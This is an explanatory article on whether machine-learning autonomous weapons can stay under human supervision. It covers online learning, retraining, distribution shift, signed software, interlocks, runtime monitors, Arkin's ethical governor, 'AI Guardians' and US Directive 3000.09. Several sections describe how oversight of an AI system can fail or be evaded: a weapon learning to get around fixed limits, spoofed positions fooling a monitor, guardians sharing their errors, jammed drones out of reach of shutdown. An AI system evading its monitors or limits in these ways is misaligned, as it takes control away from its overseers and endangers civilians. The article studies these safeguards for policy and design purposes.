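# Can AI weapons be guaranteed to stay under human supervision?

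## Autonomous weapons, machine learning and human supervision

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Some newer weapons find their targets with machine learning, so their behaviour comes from example data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Governments, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can guarantee that such weapons stay under human supervision, meaning that a person can follow what the weapon is doing and stop or redirect it in time to change the outcome.

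Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, whatever technology it contains. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes weapons that attack when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates such a weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. A landmine fits this description, although it contains no artificial intelligence. A drone that only navigates by itself, or homes in on a target a person has already picked, does not fit. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has nearly the same definition but excludes mines. It also distinguishes "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only individual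 targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

### In, on and out of the loop

One common way to classify these weapons is by the role a person plays between detection and attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, can work this way. Its software predicts where a rocket will land, may recommend holding fire if nothing of value is there, and waits for an operator to approve a launch. The system does not always have to work this way. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) report in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the choice of mode in missile defence depends on the threat and how soon it will arrive.

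In a human-on-the-loop system, the operator can only override the weapon. The standard example is Phalanx, the gun system that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within a preset range. If all three conditions are met, the gun fires unless someone stops it.

With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto an attack. One example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it hits its target. People choose the zone and the kind of target before launch. The Harpy then flies to the zone, searches for radar emissions and dives on the emitter without further human approval.

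These labels describe who holds which control, but they do not show whether anyone is supervising, because a person may have a veto and no time to use it.

Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, the operator decided whether to fire. Another 49, mainly defences for ships, bases and vehicles, could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Only four loitering weapons then in service, all Israeli, could find and attack targets entirely on their own. The ICRC reported in 2026 that human operators still watch almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians. It also warned that militaries are loosening the constraints on where they use such weapons and what they use them against.

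### How a target-recognition model learns

Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, and for most of its history it used no machine learning. The software compared a sensor signature with a library of templates. It identified a tank by its shape and height, and a submarine by its sound. A person had written the criteria and could read them. The method worked against a plain background in good weather, but produced many more false detections when the background was cluttered or the weather was bad.

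Machine learning replaces the templates. Engineers collect many images and give each one a label, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". The model is a long formula, $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the image and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. For each image it returns a score for each label. At first the scores are close to random. A training algorithm compares them with the correct label, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers then test the model on images not used in training. The model is frozen if they stop all changes to $\theta$ before the weapon enters service.

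Programmers don't write the rule that such a model uses to tell a tank from a bus, and they can't simply read it off the model's parameters. Boulanin and Verbruggen call these systems black boxes because people can observe the inputs and outputs but have trouble understanding the steps between. The training examples also limit what the model can do. They must show its targets against every sort of background and in every sort of weather that the weapon will encounter, and militaries often lack such data or keep it classified. Someone must also choose the score at which the weapon may fire, and lowering that threshold makes the weapon miss fewer tanks but attack more buses.

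### Four ways behaviour can change after approval

Suppose a defence ministry tests a weapon with one set of parameters, in one range of conditions, and approves it. The test results apply only to that combination of parameters and conditions, and the weapon can depart from it in four ways.

Online learning changes the parameters while the weapon is in use, so after each engagement the weapon differs slightly from the one the testers examined. Boulanin and Verbruggen warned that a system might learn something nobody intended if its developers had not frozen its learning. The ICRC argues that if learning alters how a weapon functions after activation, its user cannot understand or predict its output, and the weapon may count as indiscriminate by nature, which existing law forbids.

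Retraining between missions is more ordinary. If an enemy starts welding metal cages onto its vehicles, for example, engineers can add pictures of caged vehicles to the training data, produce new parameters and load them onto the fleet overnight. The model stays fixed during each flight but can differ from one day to the next. A person decides on the change and can test it before the next launch, though a war may leave little time for that. The US Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" and to check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features.

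A model whose parameters are frozen can still fail when its inputs differ from its training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which developers train a model on many landscapes but validate and tune it only in temperate Europe. The tuning makes the model perform worse in other landscapes, and the developers don't notice because they didn't test it there. Enemies will also cause such failures deliberately, with decoys and camouflage.

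Systems that each behave as tested and approved can still cause trouble together. For example, one drone might give a truck a weak score as a possible missile launcher and share the mark, and a second drone might count that mark as independent confirmation and attack. Something similar could happen between opponents' systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a border weapon that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire, and the other side could plausibly have such a weapon too. The Department of Defense asks testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but ten different systems can form 1,013 distinct groups of two or more, and no test programme will try them all.

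### What the public record of 2025 and 2026 shows

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that the use of machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research. This is no longer true. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that entered use in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even when jamming cuts the radio link. The article also describes Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust course after losing the signal and identify and prioritise targets using onboard vision.

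Any weapon that uses a trained recognition model in a war zone may meet unfamiliar conditions, so this is the best grounded of the four kinds of change in weapons already in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues maintain that the problem is already visible in deployed systems. However, they illustrate it with scenarios rather than documented attacks, so their case rests more on how such models generally behave than on a count of battlefield errors.

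There is also some evidence that machines coordinate in the field. Their survey, which draws on public data from 2019 to 2024, lists Hivemind, an American program that coordinates drone swarms, as deployed, and the US company Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator. Neither example shows that this coordination has misfired.

The American test requirement shows that the Pentagon expects its weapons to allow retraining, but not that any particular unit retrains them. The reports on the V2U cannot show whether it uses online learning. A drone that selects and attacks targets without an operator might run a frozen model or a changing one, and the two would look alike from the ground.

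Public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026. This has been disputed for years in the case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes. Just Security describes another drone, Anduril's Altius, as able to run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Whether a weapon was autonomous on a particular day can depend on a software setting or a standing order that outsiders do not see.

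### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all weapons, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires the parties to do everything feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

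The law places these duties on people. In the ICRC's reading, a commander who cannot know which target an autonomous weapon will strike must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and time in which it is active. The commander can do that only if the number of possible outcomes is small, and all four kinds of change increase that number.

### What a guarantee contains

A meaningful guarantee has four parts: a stated property, the conditions under which it holds, the evidence for it, and someone accountable if it fails. For example, a navy might guarantee that its Phalanx gun will not engage an object slower than a set speed (the property), provided that the radar measures speed correctly and nobody has changed the limit, which crews can adjust by hand (the conditions). It could offer a code inspection and a series of live trials as evidence, and name the officer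 who certified the system as the person accountable. It is harder to guarantee that "this drone will not attack civilians", because the property depends on how a trained model classifies a scene, and the conditions include any street in any weather.

"Guaranteed" can also mean proved, shown statistically, or promised. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones, but the property may fail where those assumptions don't hold. Statistical evidence puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a weapon fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this at 5 per cent gives $p \approx 3/n$. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, as long as the uses resemble the trials. The Department of Defense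 takes this statistical approach when it speaks of reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" rather than to zero. A promise gives others someone to hold to account but adds no knowledge about the weapon.

There are three positions in the debate. The first is to write fixed limits on the weapon's behaviour or learning into its code, where the weapon cannot alter them. The second, which underlies US policy, relies on testing, legal review and holding commanders responsible for the weapons they launch. The third, held by the ICRC and many governments, is that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and restrict the rest. States have discussed such a treaty for over a decade, but in November 2026 they agreed only to continue for another two years.

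They differ on four questions. Fixed limits work only if engineers can specify what supervision requires and if the limits still hold as the system learns. The case for testing and command responsibility depends heavily on whether people can supervise weapons at the speed of combat. A treaty between rivals, like any promise about code that stays secret, raises the question of whether other states can check that the limits are there.

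## The case for limits built into the weapon's code

Nobody can tell from a trained model's parameters what a weapon will do in every situation. Supporters of fixed limits therefore propose putting a small, simple check between the model and the trigger instead of trying to prove things about the model. A program that checks whether an aim point lies inside a permitted area might need a few hundred lines of unchanging code, which a person can read.

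Such a program can restrict where the weapon flies, how long it stays active and what it may fire at. It can also restrict how the weapon learns and evolves, for example by blocking every change to the parameters during a mission or by accepting new parameters only from a designated test authority.

Older autonomous weapons such as Phalanx had narrow limits by design. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that the urgent problem today is the use of modern machine learning in a wider range of operations, rather than autonomy itself. Fixed limits in a weapon's code would restore some of the earlier restrictions.

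Built-in limits would also help the commander, who on the ICRC's reading must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make. A drone that cannot leave a four-square-kilometre box or stay active for more than forty minutes leaves the commander fewer possible targets to judge. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) finds the same concern in the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons, which the court thought hard to reconcile with humanitarian law because nobody can contain their destructive force "in either space or time".

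The best argument for fixed limits is probably that they don't depend on a radio link. When an enemy jams the link to a drone such as the V2U, nobody can call the drone back, and any remaining limits on what it does have to be built into it.

However, a boundary does not put anyone in charge of what the weapon does inside it. Other fixed limits can make human involvement a condition of the attack. The code might block firing unless an operator has approved the target in the last ten seconds, or send the drone home once the link has been silent for a minute. But such limits defeat the purpose of a drone that can fight through jamming, so a military at war will most want to leave out the limits that best protect supervision.

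### Where the idea comes from

The idea of code that a weapon cannot modify has no agreed originator. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT, discussed related ideas in *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 essay in The Atlantic. They warned that control would become "elusive, if not impossible" if AI developed weapons and tactics in secret simulations. Their suggestions included auditing AI systems and correcting them when they depart from human values, and keeping the ability to disconnect AI from the network it runs on. Both measures rely on people to make the corrections rather than on code that the machine cannot change.

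Their 2021 book, *The Age of AI*, describes how code constrains AI in general, by setting the actions a system can take, the objective it pursues and the inputs it can process. AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play, found strategies no human had used, but it never moved a pawn backwards. The book adds that once an algorithm is fixed, a car trained to stop at red lights cannot suddenly start running them. The car's parameters do stay fixed, but it can still fail to recognise a red light.

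The book calls for people to be able to monitor military AI systems and shut them down or correct them if they go astray, and for rival powers to accept the same restraints. Laurence Siegel quotes the passage in Advisor Perspectives' *Henry Kissinger on the Promise and Threats of AI* (2023) and calls it "weak tea". He points out that AI is much easier to develop than a nuclear weapon, and that a decentralised system with deliberate redundancy may be hard to switch off.

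*Post-Westgate SWAT* (2014), a monograph on military software, calls for fixed rule sets alongside machine learning to prevent "self-evolving rogue autonomous lethal weapons". In an article for the US Air Force's Air University, Galliott and Scholz suggest that engineers could program in the locations of schools, hospitals and protected religious sites, and could stop an unauthorised user from firing the weapon at people. They would like states to test such features and write them into international standards for weapons reviews.

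### Unmodifiable by whom?

A limit that one party cannot change may be easy for another to change, and four parties matter here.

Protecting a limit from the learning system is the easiest task. A training algorithm adjusts only the parameters $\theta$ unless an engineer gives it access to more. If the limits sit in memory that the algorithm cannot write to, learning cannot change them. The weapon might still learn to get around a limit without changing it.

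It is harder to stop operators from changing the limits, and it isn't obvious that designers should. A crew under fire has a strong reason to loosen a limit that stops it shooting, and on Phalanx the crew can adjust the speed range by hand. But the crew may also be the first to learn that a map is out of date, or that a school has become a shelter for a different village, so a weapon that blocks rash changes may also block these corrections.

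An enemy might try to alter the limits by radio, through the supply chain or on a captured weapon. Even the ability to add places to the weapon's protected list would help the enemy, who could add the whole front line and stop the weapon from ever firing.

Limits built into the weapon cannot stop the state that owns it from removing them, because that state designed the weapon, holds the passwords, and can replace the chips or build the next batch without limits. Technology can only slow a change, record it and require two agencies to approve it. When a state calls its own weapon "unmodifiable", it is therefore only promising not to modify it, and rivals' ability to detect a breach depends on inspection.

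### Memory chips, signatures and interlocks

The simplest protection is read-only memory. Engineers store the limits in a chip during manufacture, and the weapon's processor can read the chip but has no electrical means of writing to it. Neither the learning system nor an attacker who has only a radio can change the limits, but someone with physical access to the weapon can replace the chip. Correcting a mistake also requires replacing the chip. Read-only memory therefore suits a rule such as "never fire outside the area loaded for this mission" better than it suits the area itself, which changes daily.

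Software that must change needs a signature, which the weapon checks when it starts up:

1. The test authority approves a version of the software and computes a short digital fingerprint of it. Changing a single character would give a different fingerprint.
2. The authority signs the fingerprint with a secret key, which it keeps away from the weapon.
3. A read-only chip in the weapon holds a matching public key. This key can verify signatures but cannot create them.
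4. At power-on, a small program in that chip runs before anything else. It recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature.
5. If they match, the weapon starts. If they don't, it stays off, or starts with firing disabled.

The signed package can include the model's parameters, so that the start-up check also limits learning. Engineers can still retrain a model overnight, but the fleet will not load it until the test authority has signed it. The signature shows who approved the software but does not prove that the software is good. Because the check runs only at start-up, it also cannot stop online learning from altering the parameters an hour into the flight. Unless something else blocks that change, the weapon will then be running a model that nobody signed.

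An interlock is a hardware switch in the firing circuit that the main software cannot close alone, because a separate circuit controls it, often with its own sensor. Many munitions, for example, have a device that keeps the explosive disconnected until it senses the acceleration of a launch. If a software fault sends the command to detonate before launch, the circuit is still open and the munition does not detonate.

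The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States has fitted to many of its nuclear weapons since the 1960s. It prevents a crew from arming the weapon without a code from higher authority. The United States adopted these locks partly because it kept weapons on allied bases in Europe and wanted to be sure that nobody there could use them on their own initiative. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Other devices inside the warhead keep its firing circuit disconnected until they receive a distinctive signal that a stray current is very unlikely to produce.

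This shows that a military will accept a lock on its most important weapon when the lock serves the military's own interests. But this lock has an easy task, because it only has to verify that someone with authority sent the code, and people still choose the target. The owner also hopes never to use the weapon, whereas a drone unit may attack hundreds of times a day and won't get a presidential code for each strike.

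A NATO research group has applied the interlock idea to learning software. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of its workshop, describes a two-tier design. Machine learning controls only the non-lethal tier, while a person or conventional software controls the weapons. The weapons are physically separate, out of reach of "even a rogue autonomous agent". The group kept the passage in its *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018).

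The group was writing about software that defends a vehicle's or missile's computers against hackers. The separation makes sense for such software because it does not need to fire anything. A target-recognition model cannot be isolated this way, because its output is the reason for firing. Some connection has to carry the aim point from the learning tier to the weapon, and the interlock can then check only what it can establish about the aim point without the model.

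### The runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks each action before the weapon carries it out. The weapon's learning system proposes an action, such as a turn or a shot, perhaps fifty times a second. The monitor calculates whether the action would keep the weapon inside its limits and, if not, substitutes a fallback that engineers chose in advance.

For movement, engineers can do this with a proof. Let $x$ be the state of the drone, meaning its position and velocity. Let $h(x)$ be a function that is positive when the drone is inside its limits, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The safe set is then every state with $h(x) \ge 0$. The monitor allows only actions that satisfy

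$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all.

This is enough because the derivative of $e^{\alpha t}h$ is $e^{\alpha t}(dh/dt + \alpha h)$, which the rule keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$. A drone that starts inside the limits stays inside them, whatever the learning system proposes.

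Suppose a drone must not cross a straight border. Let $h$ be its distance from the border in metres and $v$ the speed at which it approaches. Then $dh/dt = -v$, and the rule becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ per second, the drone may approach at up to 100 metres per second when it is a kilometre away, 50 at 500 metres, and 10 at 100 metres.

This version has a flaw. At one kilometre and 100 metres per second, the drone would have to slow by 10 metres per second every second to stay within the rule. If it can brake at only half that rate, the monitor will demand something the drone cannot do. Engineers fix this by subtracting the stopping distance. With $a$ as the strongest braking available,

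$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the border. If $u$ is the drone's acceleration towards the border, then $dh/dt = -v - vu/a$, and the rule becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

A drone flying at 50 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 250 metres to stop. At that speed, a kilometre from the border, $h$ is 750 and the drone may accelerate by up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 750 metres, $h$ is 500 and it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 250 metres, $h$ is zero and it must brake fully, which stops it at the border. Full braking always satisfies the rule, so the monitor always has an action it can permit.

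The proof assumes that the monitor has the drone's true position. If the measured position can be wrong by up to 30 metres, engineers can subtract another 30 metres from $h$. But if an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals that shift the measured position by ten kilometres, the drone can cross the border while the monitor still places it on the right side. The calculation also ignores wind. The monitor stops the drone at the border but not a missile that the drone fires, so it needs a separate check on aim points.

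*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says such constraints are appealing because satisfying one gives "a mathematical certainty that a particular state will never be reached". The paper goes much too far when it adds that researchers have used constraints in armed robots to guarantee that the robots will always obey the laws of war. The certainty covers only quantities the monitor can measure, like distance and speed, and few rules of humanitarian law are defined by such quantities.

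A monitor avoids one problem with other kinds of inspection. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) includes a proof that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether a given piece of its code will ever run, so an inspector cannot guarantee finding every hidden function in arbitrary software. The monitor checks the proposed action rather than the program that produced it, and engineers can keep the monitor's own code simple enough to verify.

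Designers must also choose a fallback, and sometimes no good one exists. A quadcopter can hover or fly home. A loitering munition can dive into an empty field if one is within reach. A missile two seconds from impact may have no harmless option left. If a ship's gun is the last defence against an incoming missile, holding fire may mean that the missile kills the crew. Designers therefore have to decide whose lives to put in danger before they know the situation.

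*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) argues that a safety case for a system is useful only in its intended context, including the threats the designers assumed, and should adapt as that context changes. Fixed code does not remove the need to revisit the safety case. The paper also notes that investigators can more easily trace the cause of a failure if the system always takes the same action in the same state. After a bad strike, a monitor's log could show which limits were loaded and whether the monitor blocked anything, provided the log survives.

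### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, designed a monitor meant to enforce the law of war. He described it in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

Programmers first translate the relevant humanitarian law and the mission's rules of engagement into constraints. Some constraints forbid an attack, for example on anything inside the coordinates of a hospital. Others oblige the robot to attack, for example under an order to destroy a particular kind of target. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor allows it only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor also estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a weapon and an aim point that would reduce it.

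Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls the device an "Ethical Adaptor" and stresses that, by default, the robot does not fire if it is unsure of a target's identity or of which rules apply. A human operator can override this default after a warning that the attack may be a war crime. The limit therefore binds the robot but not its operator, and another military could copy the design and make "fire" the default.

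Arkin's argument for building limits into a weapon's code rests on how badly people behave in war. He relied mainly on a survey by the US Army's medical command during the Iraq War, in which soldiers reported abuses they had committed or seen. A robot feels no anger over a dead friend and has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin asked only that the robot do better than the average soldier. This is a reasonable standard for choosing between two ways of fighting, but it is not a guarantee, since a robot could meet it and still kill civilians regularly.

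The article applies the design to the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, and argues that a drone with Arkin's governor would not have fired on its own. That depends on whether the drone had a list of protected sites loaded. US investigators found that the attacking aircraft had taken off in a hurry without its list, and that its communications then failed. Without the hospital's coordinates, the governor could not have identified it as protected. A stricter rule, under which a weapon cannot fire without a valid list, might well have prevented the attack, and engineers can put such a rule in read-only memory.

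Human Rights Watch objected that no sensor or software could tell combatants from civilians, so programming the rule into a robot would achieve nothing. The article replies that research should settle whether this is true, and that some distinctions are easy, such as recognizing a large red cross on a roof. Both points are fair, but recognizing a red cross helps only people in buildings marked with one.

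A second objection is that nobody can write a rule for every situation on a battlefield. The article concedes this and proposes supplementing Arkin's rules with neural networks that learn moral habits from experience, much as children do. Arkin rejects this because, if the robot's moral competence is inside a black box, the robot cannot justify its choices and the operator cannot reliably predict them. The article answers that people are unpredictable too, and make up their justifications afterwards. For anyone who wants a fixed limit, Arkin is right, because a governor that learns would need another system to limit it.

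*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects to the governor on military grounds. It argues that the governor would slow a system that has to act fast, and would block lawful attacks, making the weapon ineffective. It also objects that the governor cannot learn, so people must make every adjustment. The objection about speed is weak for simple rules, because a computer can compare an aim point with a list of coordinates in far less than a second. Blocking lawful attacks is a real drawback. The governor is a fixed limit because it cannot learn.

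### AI Guardians

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed using a second AI system for oversight in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a 2017 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. The magazine drew attention to the proposal again in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2021), when governments met to discuss autonomous weapons.

The proposal is modelled on ordinary organisations, in which factory workers have supervisors and businesses have auditors. Operational AI systems would do the work, and oversight systems called "AI Guardians" would keep it within set limits. In a weapon, for example, a guardian would stop attacks on the kinds of places the US military has ruled out, including mosques, schools and dams. It would also stop the weapon from relying on a single source of intelligence.

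Checking the list of places needs no AI, since a plain monitor can compare coordinates. The rule about sources is harder to enforce than it looks. When drones share their marks, the guardian could count one sighting as two sources unless it tracks where each piece of information came from.

The Etzionis give two reasons for using AI rather than human supervisors. The first is that modern AI systems are so opaque that people will need other AI programs to understand and control them. The second is that only a machine can react in time if, say, a child runs into the target area. The second reason is better. A guardian program that understood the other system's reasoning would be useful, but it can veto an attack on a school if it knows only where the school is. To notice the child, though, it needs a camera and a trained model, which make it vulnerable to the same errors as the system it oversees.

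The Etzionis anticipate this objection. They answer that designers build first-line systems for efficiency and guardians for oversight, that guardians would earn reputations as auditors do, and that a third layer could monitor the second. A second layer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first system wrongly marks a civilian vehicle as a target once in 1,000 times, and the guardian misses one in 100 such errors. Together they fail once in 100,000 times. But if both were trained on the same photographs, the guardian might miss half of the errors, and the pair would fail once in 2,000 times. Giving the guardian a different kind of sensor would probably help more than adding a third layer trained on the same data. Reputation seems a poor safeguard for weapons, because a guardian's reputation would suffer only after people had died.

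They also use driverless cars as an example, suggesting that these might learn from other drivers to break the speed limit. They cite the 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla travelling nine miles per hour over the limit. But the driver had set that speed himself, so an overseer that checked only for bad learning would have missed it.

The Etzionis quote the question "who will guard the guardians?" and admit that they know of no way to construct a perfect system. A scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale's bioethics centre replied in *Eyes on AI*, published in the same magazine that autumn. The reply faults the Etzionis' essay for never mentioning humanitarian law and for implying that the dispute is mainly about banning fully autonomous weapons. According to the reply, the central question is what human control the law should require even when a person is in or on the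 loop. It does not discuss the guardians directly, but it calls current learning systems black boxes whose impact people cannot always control. If so, a guardian built from such a system would have the same problem.

Their last safeguard is people, who remain "the guardian of the AI Guardians" and should be able to shut down both layers, for instance to stop every weapon when the enemy surrenders. But a drone whose communications are jammed will not receive the shutdown order. A timer in read-only memory would still end that drone's mission, and it needs no information about the war to do so.

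## The case for testing, review and command responsibility

Someone has to set a drone's timer, decide whether the drone is fit to launch, and take the blame if it was not. The US government and many military lawyers hold that such decisions keep a weapon under human supervision, and that no single technical safeguard can replace them. Engineers test the weapon, lawyers review it, senior officials approve it, trained operators set its mission, and a commander is responsible for the launch. Most of this happens before the weapon takes off, so under this view the person watching it in flight has less to do than "supervision" ordinarily implies.

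### Directive 3000.09

The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits in it.

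The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. US officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A captain who checks that no friendly aircraft are near before switching Phalanx to automatic has exercised judgment, even though the system then fires on its own. An operator who approves forty targets an hour because a screen recommends them controls each shot but may not be exercising any judgment. Cases like these are the main reason for preferring judgment to control. However, a standard that can fit any weapon doesn't rule any out, so limits on weapons have to come mostly from the directive's other requirements.

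The most concrete of these requirements is that a weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack radars in one valley for thirty minutes. If the time runs out, or wind carries the munition over the ridge, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. If the enemy has jammed the link, it must end the attack. Engineers would probably meet this requirement with a timer and a boundary check, which are themselves fixed limits.

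An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. At the first review they check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second they check that operators have adequate training and that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment and data.

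Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects such as missiles, in attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

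The semi-autonomous exemption is the hardest to police, because it depends on what the operator selected. An operator who picks out six tanks crossing a bridge has selected a specific group, so a weapon that attacks only those six is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of that model, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not count a model of tank as a specific group. The same drone could have both modes, in which case it needs the review, as does a semi-autonomous weapon that gains an autonomous mode through a software update.

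### Legal review and retesting

Lawyers must review whether acquiring or modifying any such weapon is consistent with domestic and international law. Most countries have accepted a similar duty under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts its reviews as a matter of policy.

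A lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether anyone can direct it at a military target. The lawyer can answer the last question for a rifle with results from a firing range, but for a trained model has to rely on the engineers' test data. The legal opinion is therefore only as reliable as that data, and goes out of date when the data does.

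The directive's retesting rule is meant to keep that evidence current. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification and testing. The rule covers a model that engineers retrain overnight, because new parameters are clearly a change to the system, although it does not mention machine learning. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much testing is appropriate. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink by about half.

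The details of the rule suit older software better than trained models. The directive describes a weapon by its operating states and a matrix of the moves it can make between them. The states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning home. A new or revised state needs tailored tests, and a change to the matrix may require testing the whole weapon again. Retraining might change which vehicles cause the weapon to go from tracking to attacking without adding a state or changing the permitted moves. On a narrow reading of the directive, that retraining would not trigger the full retest.

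Online learning is even harder to fit under the rule, because nobody can retest the weapon between engagements. The directive does not specify whether the rule bans such learning in practice or requires testers to approve the learning procedure in advance, along with every model it could produce.

Larger changes require a new senior review. These include substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, targets, operating environments or expected enemy countermeasures. Moving a weapon from forests to a desert could therefore send it back to the three officials, even if its model had not changed. But this applies only to changes outside what they approved before, so a broader first approval means that fewer later changes need a new senior review.

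### The directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated version appears to have been made public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomes the update but argues that it should also redefine an autonomous weapon. People still take the term to mean a drone or a munition, but software that commands many drones could choose the targets for all of them. CSIS wants the definition to include that software. This matters for supervision because thorough tests of each drone would not reveal a fault in the software that assigns their targets.

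In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, the procedure for deciding what to fire at. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes it as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that future war may require fully autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers future systems, but the official's assurance doesn't commit the Pentagon to the same limits on the next generation of weapons.

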